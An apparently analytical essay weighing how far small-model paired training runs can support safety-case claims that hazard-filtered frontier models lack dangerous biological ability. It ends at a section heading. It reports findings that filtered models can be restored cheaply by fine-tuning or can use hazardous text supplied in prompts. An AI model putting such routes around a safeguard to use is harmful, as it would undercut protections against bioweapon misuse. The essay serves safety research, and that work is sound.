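# How much weight safety cases can place on small-model evidence about pretraining hazard filters

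## Hazard filters, small training runs and the inability claim

A hazard filter finds and removes text about a dangerous subject, such as making biological weapons, before a developer trains a language model on what remains. A model that has never seen a body of knowledge should have little of it to pass on, however cleverly a user asks. Researchers can measure the effect by training two small models, one with the filter and one without, and comparing them. Repeating that comparison with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) usually costs too much, so developers have to rely heavily on the small-model results. Using those results to claim that a filtered frontier model is unable to help anyone cause serious harm requires a chain of premises, and the experiments support some of these much better than others.

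Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. Small research models have tens of millions of parameters, and frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. The standard measure of error is the loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.30. Fine-tuning then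 continues the same process on a much smaller and more specialised set of text.

Researchers who study filtering compute the loss separately for text on the subject the filter should remove, called the forget domain, and text on the subjects it should leave intact, called the retain domain. A good filter raises the loss on the forget domain and leaves the loss on the retain domain about the same.

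### How a hazard filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail a filter for text related to biological weapons. The filter first checks each document against a list of characteristic terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific papers that experts had marked as relevant. The companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, gives the list's length as about 6,000 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, nearly 92% of the pretraining documents, go straight into the training set. This step uses plain string matching, which takes almost no compute.

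The remaining 8% go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It assigns each document a probability of being hazardous. This helps identify harmless documents, such as an epidemiology lecture or a news story that happens to mention two pathogens. Because the classifier reads so little of the corpus, running it took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the main model.

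In the last step, the filter removes documents that score above a cut-off, and every choice of cut-off involves a trade-off. A low cut-off gives high recall, so the filter catches most of the hazardous text, but it also removes vaccine research and veterinary manuals. A high cut-off gives high precision, so most of what the filter removes is hazardous, but there is more leakage, which is hazardous text that the filter misses and the model then trains on.

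Rathi and Radford (2026) measured this trade-off in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, with medicine as the domain to forget and biology as the neighbouring subject to protect. They varied the cut-off so that the filter took between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. Token filtering targets only the hazardous words and passages in a document, whereas document filtering keeps or removes the whole document. For a given rise in medical loss, token filtering did less damage to biology. A token filter can leave the hazardous words visible to the model without training it to predict them, or replace them with a blank placeholder. It has to use context to identify those words, since "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security.

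O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining set. Scores on most general benchmarks barely changed, which EleutherAI took as a sign that filtering too little is the more common mistake. That seems right for a general-purpose research model, though a developer with paying customers in biology might weigh the losses differently.

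Filters also have a limit that no cut-off can fix, because a classifier detects text *about* the hazardous subject, while the developer wants to remove text that *improves ability* in it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that the two sets overlap but differ, because some training text can strengthen a capability without containing any of the relevant knowledge.

### Paired runs and their price

To measure a filter's effect, researchers use a paired run, in which they train two models with the same architecture, number of parameters, training settings and amount of text, but filter the data for only one. EleutherAI bases its causal claims on this design, reasoning that if nothing else changed, any difference in ability must come from the filter. Filtering shrinks the training set, so researchers have to make up the lost text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more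 than one full pass through the data, while Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, drew the filtered set from a larger pool. Their pair of medium-sized models at Anthropic scored 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous science. Guessing earns 25%, so the filter removed a third of the score above chance.

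Differences in loss are harder to read than exam scores, because a gap of 0.1 may be trivial or large depending on how hard the last 0.1 was to gain. Researchers therefore convert loss into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use the compute ratio. Let s(ℓ) be the training step at which the unfiltered model reached loss ℓ on the forget domain. Then

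compute ratio = s(final loss of the filtered model) / s(final loss of the unfiltered model).

In one of their tests, on children's stories sorted by topic, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines had a compute ratio of 0.65 on that topic, meaning the unfiltered model had done equally well on it after 65% of its training. Rathi and Radford report a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. They calculate it from unfiltered models of different sizes rather than from the history of one run, so a slowdown is not simply the inverse of the compute ratio. Their best-known figure is a 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine for a 1.8-billion-parameter model.

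The problem is that these models were trained with far less compute than frontier models. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models was trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP by the common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. In July 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 20,000 times the compute of each O'Brien model and more than a million times that of Rathi and Radford's largest model. Frontier training compute has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap widens every year if experiments stay the same size.

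Training cost rises with compute. Epoch AI estimates the cost of a run by dividing its FLOP by the chips' actual speed and multiplying the resulting hours by the hourly price of a chip. With Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and costing $2 an hour, a 6.9-billion-parameter model of this kind would cost about $32,000 and a run of Grok 4's size about $700 million. The second figure is rough, but it is consistent with Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, which shows the record cost now in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

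A paired run at that size doubles the training cost, and nobody intends to release the second model. Roland and colleagues call separate filtered models "prohibitively costly at frontier scale". That is a little too strong if read as a claim about what is possible. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* looks at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and finds that most of their research compute goes to work other than final training runs. A large developer could probably find the compute for one unfiltered twin, but it would give up months of work on its next model, and developers have shown little willingness to do that. Instead, they and outside researchers use small proxy runs, which are pretraining runs far below frontier size, to predict what the filter would do to the big model.

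### Safety cases and the inability claim

A developer who wants a filter to count toward a model's safety has to include it in an argument that others can check. In other dangerous industries, that argument is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Formal safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

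*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope states which system the case covers and under what conditions. In the paper's sketch, it also allows for a year's worth of better prompting and tooling after release, plus some further training, after which the developer must write a new case. The objective is the standard the system has to meet, such as a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand or more people. The arguments connect the evidence to that objective. The developer bears the burden of proof, since reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise.

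A safety case has to be about outcomes, which here means what the filtered model can and cannot do. "We filtered the training data" is no more an argument for safety than "we followed the design manual". The case also has to cover one particular system. A finding that hazard filters work in general is relevant evidence, but it is not yet evidence about the model awaiting release.

The simplest argument about a model is that it lacks a dangerous ability. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define this inability claim as one that holds even without safeguards. They distinguish it from a control argument, in which safeguards hold back an ability the model has, and from an argument that the model can be trusted not to misuse its ability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) words the inability claim very strictly,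 saying that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The same passage offers refusal training as support, but refusal training only teaches a model to decline requests, and the knowledge remains available to anyone who can get round the refusals. Under Goemans and colleagues' definitions, it therefore belongs under control. A hazard filter fits an inability claim much better because it acts on what the model knows.

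This is also why filters have begun to interest people who write safety cases. Buhl and colleagues expected the first frontier safety cases to rest on inability, and expected that argument to fail as models crossed successive capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability above which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. In biology that point came quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training who wanted biological weapons, and OpenAI's decision to treat its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution. A hazard filter is meant to restore the inability claim by producing a model that is generally strong but ignorant of one subject.

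Goemans and colleagues use cyberattacks as an example to show how to build an inability argument from claims, arguments and evidence. The top claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too vague to test, so the developer breaks it down using two kinds of step. The first, decomposition, splits a claim into parts that jointly cover it. Cyber risk becomes a list of specific scenarios, one of which is that the model lifts a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly either, so the second step, substitution, replaces it with a claim about something similar that evaluators can test: the model scores below an apprentice's level on a set of hacking exercises. Test results then serve as the evidence.

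Each step depends on a side-claim that needs defending. The list of scenarios must be complete, and the exercises must resemble the real task closely enough. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters, the specific ways in which the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the model does badly on, or stop elicitation too early. Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools and further training, and a low score after too little of it is weak evidence of what a determined user would get.

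In the cyber template, the developer substitutes exercises for real attacks but tests the model that is awaiting release. An inability argument from small proxy runs also substitutes a smaller model for that one, and often a different subject for the hazardous one. Rathi and Radford, for example, filtered medical content because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show any signal on actual dangerous capabilities. Each substitution needs its own side-claim, which is easy to overlook when the only evidence shown is a chart of small models with an encouraging trend.

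### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument from small proxy runs to the release of a frontier model has these premises:

1. The small runs measured a real effect of the filter.
2. The effect persists at frontier size.
3. The effect leaves the frontier model's absolute ability below the capability threshold.
4. The test scores stand for ability to cause harm under real conditions of use.
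5. Being below the threshold makes this release acceptable.

The argument needs all five. They can fail independently, and the consequences differ.

If the small runs did not measure a real effect, there is nothing to extrapolate. The difference between the paired models might be noise, a quirk of the test, or a sign that the filtered model is a bit worse at everything. These errors are easy to make with small models. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller unfiltered models did so badly on medical exams that no filter could have shown an effect there, so they used loss instead. Good controls help a lot. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, delayed chess models' skill at responding to check by withholding the training signal for it. Withholding the same density of signal at random positions caused no delay, so the delay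 came from which signal they removed, not how much. This premise is the easiest of the five to secure, because anyone who doubts a small run can repeat it with little compute.

The problem of scale transfer is whether the filter's effect persists at frontier size. If it doesn't, the large model may have picked up knowledge that the small ones missed, and without an unfiltered twin no comparison would reveal it. Results so far are mostly encouraging. Roland and colleagues found that filters had a larger effect in larger models, up to about 5 billion parameters, but there are doubts about larger sizes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) argues that larger models need more accurate filters because the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether larger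 models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. *DETER* (2026), which studied a related method in models of up to about a billion parameters, explicitly warns that its medical results do not establish the same trends for hazardous capabilities or for bigger models.

Even if the filter's effect carries over in full, it is a difference between two models, while the threshold applies to the ability of one. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences, with and without viral proteins, and scored them on predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's score by 0.196 on a correlation scale, and the filtered model's by 0.071. The filter's effect grew with size, but the filtered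 model still improved at the task the filter was meant to prevent. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability, because general progress on the rest of the data partly substitutes for what is missing. If the third premise is false, the model is too capable even though the filter has the full effect predicted from the small runs.

The fourth premise links scores to harm. The usual measures are loss on specialist articles and multiple-choice questions, which a model answers alone and from memory. A real user can bring documents, a search tool or a budget for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which scored close to chance when answering from memory, could make good use of hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. Maiwald and colleagues used the missing sequences and about $80 of computing time to restore the lost performance of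 even their largest protein model. If test scores do not reflect what users can do with a model, a regulator can learn almost nothing about the danger from a low score, even an accurate one.

The last premise concerns the decision to release the model. If it fails, the release is a mistake even though the inability claim is true. The threshold may be in the wrong place, and Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must justify the threshold as well as show that the model stays under it. A developer can withdraw a model that it serves from its own computers but can't recall one whose parameters are public, so Goemans and colleagues ask for more foresight before a public release of parameters. A filter for one subject also leaves every other risk unchanged.

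Small proxy runs provide direct evidence about the first premise and, by extrapolation, some evidence about the second. They also provide some evidence about the third if the trend for the filtered models themselves is regular enough to project. Even many more small runs of the same kind would add very little evidence about how people would use the model or whether the threshold is in the right place.

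### Three uses of small-model evidence

Small proxy runs can be useful before all five premises hold, depending on what they are for. Developers might want them for three quite different purposes.

Choosing between filters is the least demanding use of small-model evidence. A developer with several candidates needs the small models to put them in the right order, and that order can hold at frontier size even if every individual score changes. Training runs are hard to replace for this purpose. Chen and colleagues first ranked their classifiers on labelled documents, using a score that combines precision and recall. A large model with written instructions on what to flag scored 0.96, just ahead of a small fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. But when they pretrained models on the filtered data, a two-step filter that added the large model to the small classifier was the worst of the three they tried.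 Scores on hazardous questions rose slightly compared with no filtering at all. The small classifier alone worked well. The researchers suspect that the labelled documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble real web text. A developer who gets this choice wrong ends up with a second-best filter, which is undesirable but not catastrophic, provided that the decision to release the model does not depend on that filter.

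A more ambitious use is to support the claim that the filter helps, meaning that the frontier model has less hazardous ability than it would have had without it. This requires a real effect in the small runs and enough transfer across scale for the effect to keep its direction and some of its size. It does not require the model to be under any threshold. The claim suits a safety case that relies on several safeguards together, which is how O'Brien and colleagues recommend using filters. This is also the only use for which paired runs have no real substitute, because the frontier model has no unfiltered counterpart and the filter's effect has to be estimated from models that do.

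The most demanding use of small-model results is to replace tests of the finished model. This requires all five premises to hold, and the third must hold precisely enough to show which side of the threshold the model is on. The developer lacks an unfiltered frontier model, but the filtered one exists by the time of release and evaluators can test it. An inability claim is about that model's own level of ability, so the obvious evidence is a direct measurement with serious elicitation, rather than an extrapolation from models thousands of times smaller. Such an extrapolation is most useful before the large run starts, when there is nothing yet to test and the developer has to decide what to leave out of the data. Once the model exists, it might still help evaluators judge whether a low score is believable or whether they failed to elicit what the model knows.

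## How the effect of filtering changes with model size

The best evidence on whether small-model results hold for larger models comes from three studies published in 2026. Each trained filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, and in all three the filter reduced capability in the forget domain more as the models grew. O'Brien and colleagues trained larger language models than any of these studies did, but at only one size, so their results cannot show how the effect changes with size.

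Rathi and Radford trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At each size they compared an unfiltered model with three filtered ones. One used document filtering, and two used token filtering, which either left the medical words visible ("masking") or replaced them with blanks ("removal"). They trained the models on about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. They used a collection of educational web pages because even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did badly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text. Only about 23% of the documents in this collection contained no medical tokens, whereas the material targeted by a biological weapons filter would be far rarer.

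Roland and colleagues tested up to a larger size, with seven compute-optimal models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They mainly studied a method called GRAM, which confines each risky subject to a removable part of the network, and they trained filtered models as a baseline. The general training text was web pages, code and scientific papers. They added a further 1% of specialist text, split equally between virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.

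The study's trend up to 5 billion parameters is about cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, which matters to anyone citing it as evidence about biology. At each size, the filter removed those three subjects and kept virology. The summary post by Roland and colleagues describes the widening gap as a gap on virology, but that does not fit the design in the paper. The team trained models without virology only at 800 million parameters.

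Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, studied protein language models. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and these models learn by predicting hidden letters. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on 315 billion tokens. They tried four filters. The narrowest removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences), and the broadest removed all viral proteins and similar proteins from other organisms (4.8%). At 3 billion parameters, they could train only an unfiltered model and models with the two broadest filters.

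### Compute slowdown and compute ratio

The two language-model studies both convert loss into compute, but they do it in ways that give very different numbers.

To calculate a compute slowdown, Rathi and Radford take the final losses of their unfiltered models and plot them against training compute, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, so the loss follows a power law:

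L(C) = k × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and k and α are constants that describe the line. A filtered model used compute C_f and finished with loss L_f on medical text. The researchers find the point on the line where an unfiltered model would have the same loss and read off its compute, C_b. The slowdown is C_f / C_b. If the power law is exact, this equals

slowdown = (L_f / L_b)^(1/α)

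where L_b is the loss of an unfiltered model with the same compute as the filtered one.

The exponent 1/α makes the slowdown very sensitive to loss. If α is 0.1, for example, a filtered model whose loss is 40% higher than that of its unfiltered counterpart has a slowdown of 1.4 to the tenth power, or about 29. If its loss is 2.4 times as high, the slowdown is over 6,000. A modest difference in loss can therefore produce a large slowdown, and a small error in the loss becomes a larger error in the slowdown.

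Rathi and Radford found that models with 1.8 billion parameters had a slowdown of about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Both slowdowns were larger in larger models. On the logarithmic plot, the filtered models improved along roughly straight lines, as the unfiltered models did, but less steeply.

The figure of 7,000 depends on extrapolating the power law beyond the data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model used about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the smallest about 4.5 × 10¹⁷, so the largest slowdown that could be read directly from these models is roughly 900. With a slowdown of 7,000, the matching unfiltered model would have used about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, about an eighth of what the smallest one used. The power law may well hold at that scale, but the researchers did not test it there. The figure for document filtering is better supported because it corresponds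 to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, well inside the range they trained.

The compute ratio needs only one unfiltered run at each size. Roland and colleagues measured the unfiltered model's loss on each subject about 100 times during its training and fitted a smooth curve,

L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the training step and A, s₀ and α are constants chosen to fit the measurements. Both training steps in the ratio, one for each model's final loss, come from this curve.

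Inverting the compute ratio would understate the slowdown from filtering, because the ratio uses a large unfiltered model partway through training instead of a smaller one that has finished. The large model's parameters have not yet been trained on enough text to be useful, so a smaller finished model would usually have a lower loss for the same compute. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, also matters. Roland and colleagues kept it constant for most of training and lowered it over the final 10% of steps, which typically reduces the loss. The filtered model's loss is measured after that final phase, while the unfiltered model's loss is taken from before it. For both reasons, the unfiltered model seems to need more compute to reach a given loss, which brings the compute ratio closer to 1 and makes the filter look weaker.

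At 200 million parameters, GRAM and a second method that closely imitates filtering had compute ratios between 0.61 and 0.70 on the removed subjects. Inverted, these ratios are factors of 1.4 to 1.6, far smaller than Rathi and Radford's 30 and 7,000.

Some of that difference comes from the filters. Rathi and Radford ran a classifier over every token in their corpus. Roland and colleagues left out specialist collections whose subject they already knew, but they describe no step that removed nuclear physics or cybersecurity from the general web pages, so their filtered models could still have learned a good deal about both. The two sets of numbers therefore don't show that one team's filter was thousands of times better than the other's, but the trend runs in the same direction in both studies.

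### How much of the trend is about ability

A trend in loss is useful to a safety case only if it reflects a trend in what the models can do. Rathi and Radford's loss measure somewhat favours their filter. They removed from the medical test text the tokens that their labelling method did not count as medical, and they had used the same method to train the token classifier. The test therefore concentrates on the kind of word that the filter was built to catch. They acknowledge part of this problem, which is that masking acts directly on the model's training to predict those words.

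They therefore also gave their largest models exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no noticeable effect in other subjects. On everyday health questions, a language model acting as judge rated the token-filtered models' answers correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults get botulism, one of these models listed bullying and social media as causes. Document filtering affected the answers less.

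These results make it much more believable that the loss reflects real ignorance, at least at 1.8 billion parameters. But they don't show how the effect changes with model size, because the smaller unfiltered models were too weak for the exams to show any effect. Both this study and that of Roland and colleagues rely on loss as evidence that filtering gets *more* effective with size.

Rathi and Radford also tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell medical tokens from other tokens. Small models with token filtering did worse than unfiltered ones, but the difference shrank as the models grew. Larger filtered models therefore still learn to recognise the subject, even though they have little knowledge of it, which is useful for teaching them to refuse medical questions. The result also shows that the effects of filtering need not all grow with model size.

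Maiwald and colleagues provide the best check on this point because they measured loss and performance on two tests of ability at all five model sizes. In the first test, the model ranks mutations by how much they change a protein, and the score is the correlation between this ranking and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement. In the second, the researchers use the model's internal activity to predict which amino acids touch when the protein folds.

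Filtering out all viral proteins lowered the mutation score on viruses by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. There was no statistically clear drop at the three smaller sizes. On the folding test, accuracy on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters, 1.7 at 650 million and 2.8 at 3 billion. Scores on non-viral proteins stayed about the same or rose slightly. Loss on viral proteins got worse at every size. A team that tested only models up to 150 million parameters could have concluded that the filter raised loss without harming mutation prediction, which would have been wrong for larger models.

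The broadest filter's advantage over the narrowest also grew with model size. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broadest by 0.161, although the broadest removed 42 times as many sequences. Developers who use small proxy runs to choose a filter may therefore see little benefit from a strict filter that would be worthwhile in a larger model.

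### Why the gap widens

Roland and colleagues offer an explanation, which they describe as speculation. A small model that trains on nuclear physics papers mostly gets better at predicting grammar, common words and the general shape of scientific prose. It can learn these from other text, so removing the physics papers has little effect on it. A larger model has already learned these general patterns, and more of its improvement on physics comes from the physics itself. A filtered model of the same size cannot get that improvement from other text, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with size.

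Some other evidence fits this well. When Roland and colleagues looked at individual words in a few example sentences, the filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on specialist terms such as "fission" and "latency", but about as well on ordinary words. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering reduced prediction quality most for the virus families that the unfiltered model predicted best, with a correlation of about 0.5 at both 650 million and 3 billion parameters. A model that has learned more from a family's own sequences loses more when those sequences are removed.

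In the two language-model studies, the larger models also trained on more text, which complicates the comparison across sizes. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, the unfiltered model trained on about 2.4 million tokens on each specialist subject at the smallest size and about 250 million at the largest. The filtered model trained on none of the removed specialist text at either size. The gap between the two may have widened because larger models learn more from a given body of text, or because the filter removed about a hundred times as much of it.

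The developer of a frontier-size model can train on ten times as much general text, but there may not be ten times as much good text on how to enhance a virus. If growth in specialist text causes most of the trend, the trend should weaken once that text runs out.

The protein study helps separate the two causes because its models all trained on the same number of tokens from the same collection. The filter withheld the same sequences from the smallest and largest models, and the gap still grew, so size alone can widen it, at least for proteins. However, the researchers trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the models whose design they copied. The filter's effect at 650 million and 3 billion parameters was still growing when they stopped, so their figures for the largest models are probably too low.

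### Averages and single runs

In the protein study, the average effect of filtering grew with model size, but the effect differed greatly between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss on viral proteins. The filter also lowered the average mutation score by 0.342 across six sets of laboratory measurements on retroviruses, but by only 0.018 across nine sets on the family that includes influenza. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the filter had reduced the score.

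For a safety case about influenza, the headline result is nearly irrelevant, even though the filter had removed every influenza protein from the training data. This may be partly because protein models of this design are already not very good at viruses, so for many families they had little ability to lose. A hazard filter for language models could similarly appear to work very well on the subject as a whole because it removes a lot of textbook virology, while having little effect on the few skills that a would-be attacker lacks. None of the three studies breaks down a hazardous subject in a way that would reveal this.

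The largest models also have the fewest repeats. Two training runs with identical settings differ slightly because the parameters start from random values and the text arrives in a random order. Roland and colleagues trained three versions of each model below 2 billion parameters and only one at 2 billion and at 5 billion. Maiwald and colleagues trained one version of everything, and Rathi and Radford report no repeats of their pretraining runs. This is understandable given the cost, but the largest models have the most influence on any extrapolation, so a single unusual run at those sizes could change the slope of the whole trend.

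Roland and colleagues also changed their training procedure between sizes. Below 5 billion parameters, each update of the filtered models used one kind of text, while each update of the unfiltered models mixed several. At 5 billion, both used mixtures. In a check at 200 million parameters, the procedure made a big difference on subjects that a model had been trained on. An unfiltered model trained on unmixed updates had a compute ratio of only 0.76 on virology-type specialist text that it was supposed to retain. On removed subjects, the procedure changed the ratios of GRAM and the other imitation of filtering by at most 0.01. The change in procedure probably did not create the trend on removed subjects, though the check used one run at one size and did not include an actual filtered model.

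I would not read much into any one of these weaknesses.

### Undoing the filter at different sizes

All three teams also fine-tuned their filtered models on the removed material to see how hard it was to restore the lost ability. Their results on model size look contradictory at first.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. Larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining. For comparison, they took unfiltered models and applied unlearning, which tries to erase a subject from a model after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing the unlearning. Undoing document filtering, which most developers would find easiest to adopt, took only 1.5 times as many.

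Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took more compute in larger models, even as a share of pretraining compute. Restoring the loss on the group of viral proteins that includes those from viruses that infect bacteria took 0.3 to 0.4 exaFLOPs (units of 10¹⁸ operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion, which is $47 to $79 of rented computing time. Restoring the mutation scores took less compute, at 5 to 7 exaFLOPs for the largest model.

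Differences in the amount of pretraining help reconcile the two findings. Rathi and Radford pretrained their larger models on more text, so a given amount of fine-tuning was a smaller fraction of the total. Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model. Even in their study, the compute needed for recovery may have levelled off as a share of pretraining compute. By the usual estimate of pretraining compute, that share was about 0.1% to 0.2% at 150 million parameters, about 0.35% at 650 million, and between 0.25% and 0.4% at 3 billion.

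The researchers suggest that the rising compute needed for restoration could become a real obstacle for much larger models. It might, but well under 1% of pretraining compute is a weak barrier for anyone who could afford to run such a model seriously. The more dangerous proteins also took less compute to restore. At 650 million parameters, proteins from pathogens on official biosecurity lists took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, around a third of the compute needed for those from viruses that infect bacteria.

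Maiwald and colleagues restored some of the lost ability without using any of the missing sequences. They fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter was never meant to exclude. Its mutation score on viruses rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the original gap. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning also improved and stayed 0.091 ahead, so the filter still had a relative effect. But the filtered model's usefulness to someone who needs a certain level of ability depends on its own score rather than on that difference.

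Roland and colleagues report that their larger filtered models were harder to restore. But the test also got easier for the filter as the models grew, because the researchers used the same sample of about half a million tokens per subject at every size. For the smallest model, that was more than a fifth of the specialist text on the subject that its unfiltered counterpart had read, and for the largest it was about 0.2%. The researchers say they expected the trend for this reason. The result shows that a fixed, small amount of data helps less as models grow, but it doesn't show what a more determined user could achieve.

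### The distance to a frontier model

The rule of thumb from the previous section, six operations per parameter per token, gives the training compute for each study's largest run. Rathi and Radford trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters on about 36 billion tokens, which took 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Roland and colleagues trained 5 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, or 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Maiwald and colleagues' largest model took nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP because it was trained on far more tokens per parameter.

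The table compares these with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. It gives the range of compute each study covered and the remaining gap to Grok 4 in powers of ten, so 3 means a factor of a thousand.

| Study | Removed subject | Parameters | Largest run (FLOP) | Range covered (powers of ten) | Distance to Grok 4 (powers of ten) | Effect of filtering | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
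| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2.9 | 6.1 | Slowdown of about 30 (documents) and over 7,000 (token removal) at the largest size | No repeats reported |
| Roland and colleagues | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 50 million to 5 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 4.0 | 5.2 | Compute ratio on removed subjects falls with size | Three; one at 2 billion and above |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 2.6 | 4.9 | Mutation score on viruses down by 0.124 at the largest size | One |

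In every study, the gap between the largest model tested and frontier scale is greater than the range of model sizes tested. For Rathi and Radford it is about twice as great. The figure for the protein models is only a rough guide, because a frontier language model is a different kind of system and a protein trend can't sensibly be extended to it. Roland and colleagues' study is therefore the best starting point for an extrapolation, but the researchers say they have not checked whether the trend continues at frontier scale.

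The true distance is probably greater, because Grok 4 was released in July 2025 and many developers do not publish their training compute. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year, those of late 2026 use nearly ten times as much compute as Grok 4's, which would add almost one power of ten to each distance in the table.

The difference in scale between two models looks smaller when measured in parameters than in compute. In compute-optimal training, a model with ten times the parameters is also trained on ten times the text, so compute rises a hundredfold. A model trained with a million times more compute therefore has only a thousand times more parameters. Either measure is legitimate, but a safety case should specify which one it uses.

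Even a perfectly regular trend becomes hard to use over such a distance. Suppose the loss of unfiltered models falls with exponent α and the loss of filtered models falls with a smaller exponent β. It follows from the definition of slowdown that

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, the slowdown grows as the square root of compute, so a millionfold increase in compute multiplies it by 1,000. If β is 60% of α, the same increase multiplies it by about 250. Even if the lines stay straight, a modest error in the slope changes the predicted slowdown by a factor of four.

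Rathi and Radford call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Training a compute-optimal model of that size would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude less than Grok 4. A more useful target would be a paired run at around 10²⁴ FLOP per model, which would reduce the gap to 2.7 orders of magnitude. With H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and costing $2 an hour, the two models would cost a little under $3 million together. At the 34% and $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, they would cost about $6.6 million. Either amount is a lot for an academic group, but a small fraction of the cost of training the frontier model whose safety the developer wants to establish.

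## Why the trend could break at larger sizes

Until someone does a paired run at frontier scale, the claim that a filter's effect persists in a frontier model depends on extrapolating a trend well beyond the models that produced it. The trend might continue, level off or reverse. Several mechanisms could weaken a filter in larger models, and researchers have tested some of them at small scale. They also have a good deal of evidence on the more general question of how often small training runs lead to the right decision about data for larger ones.

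### Leakage

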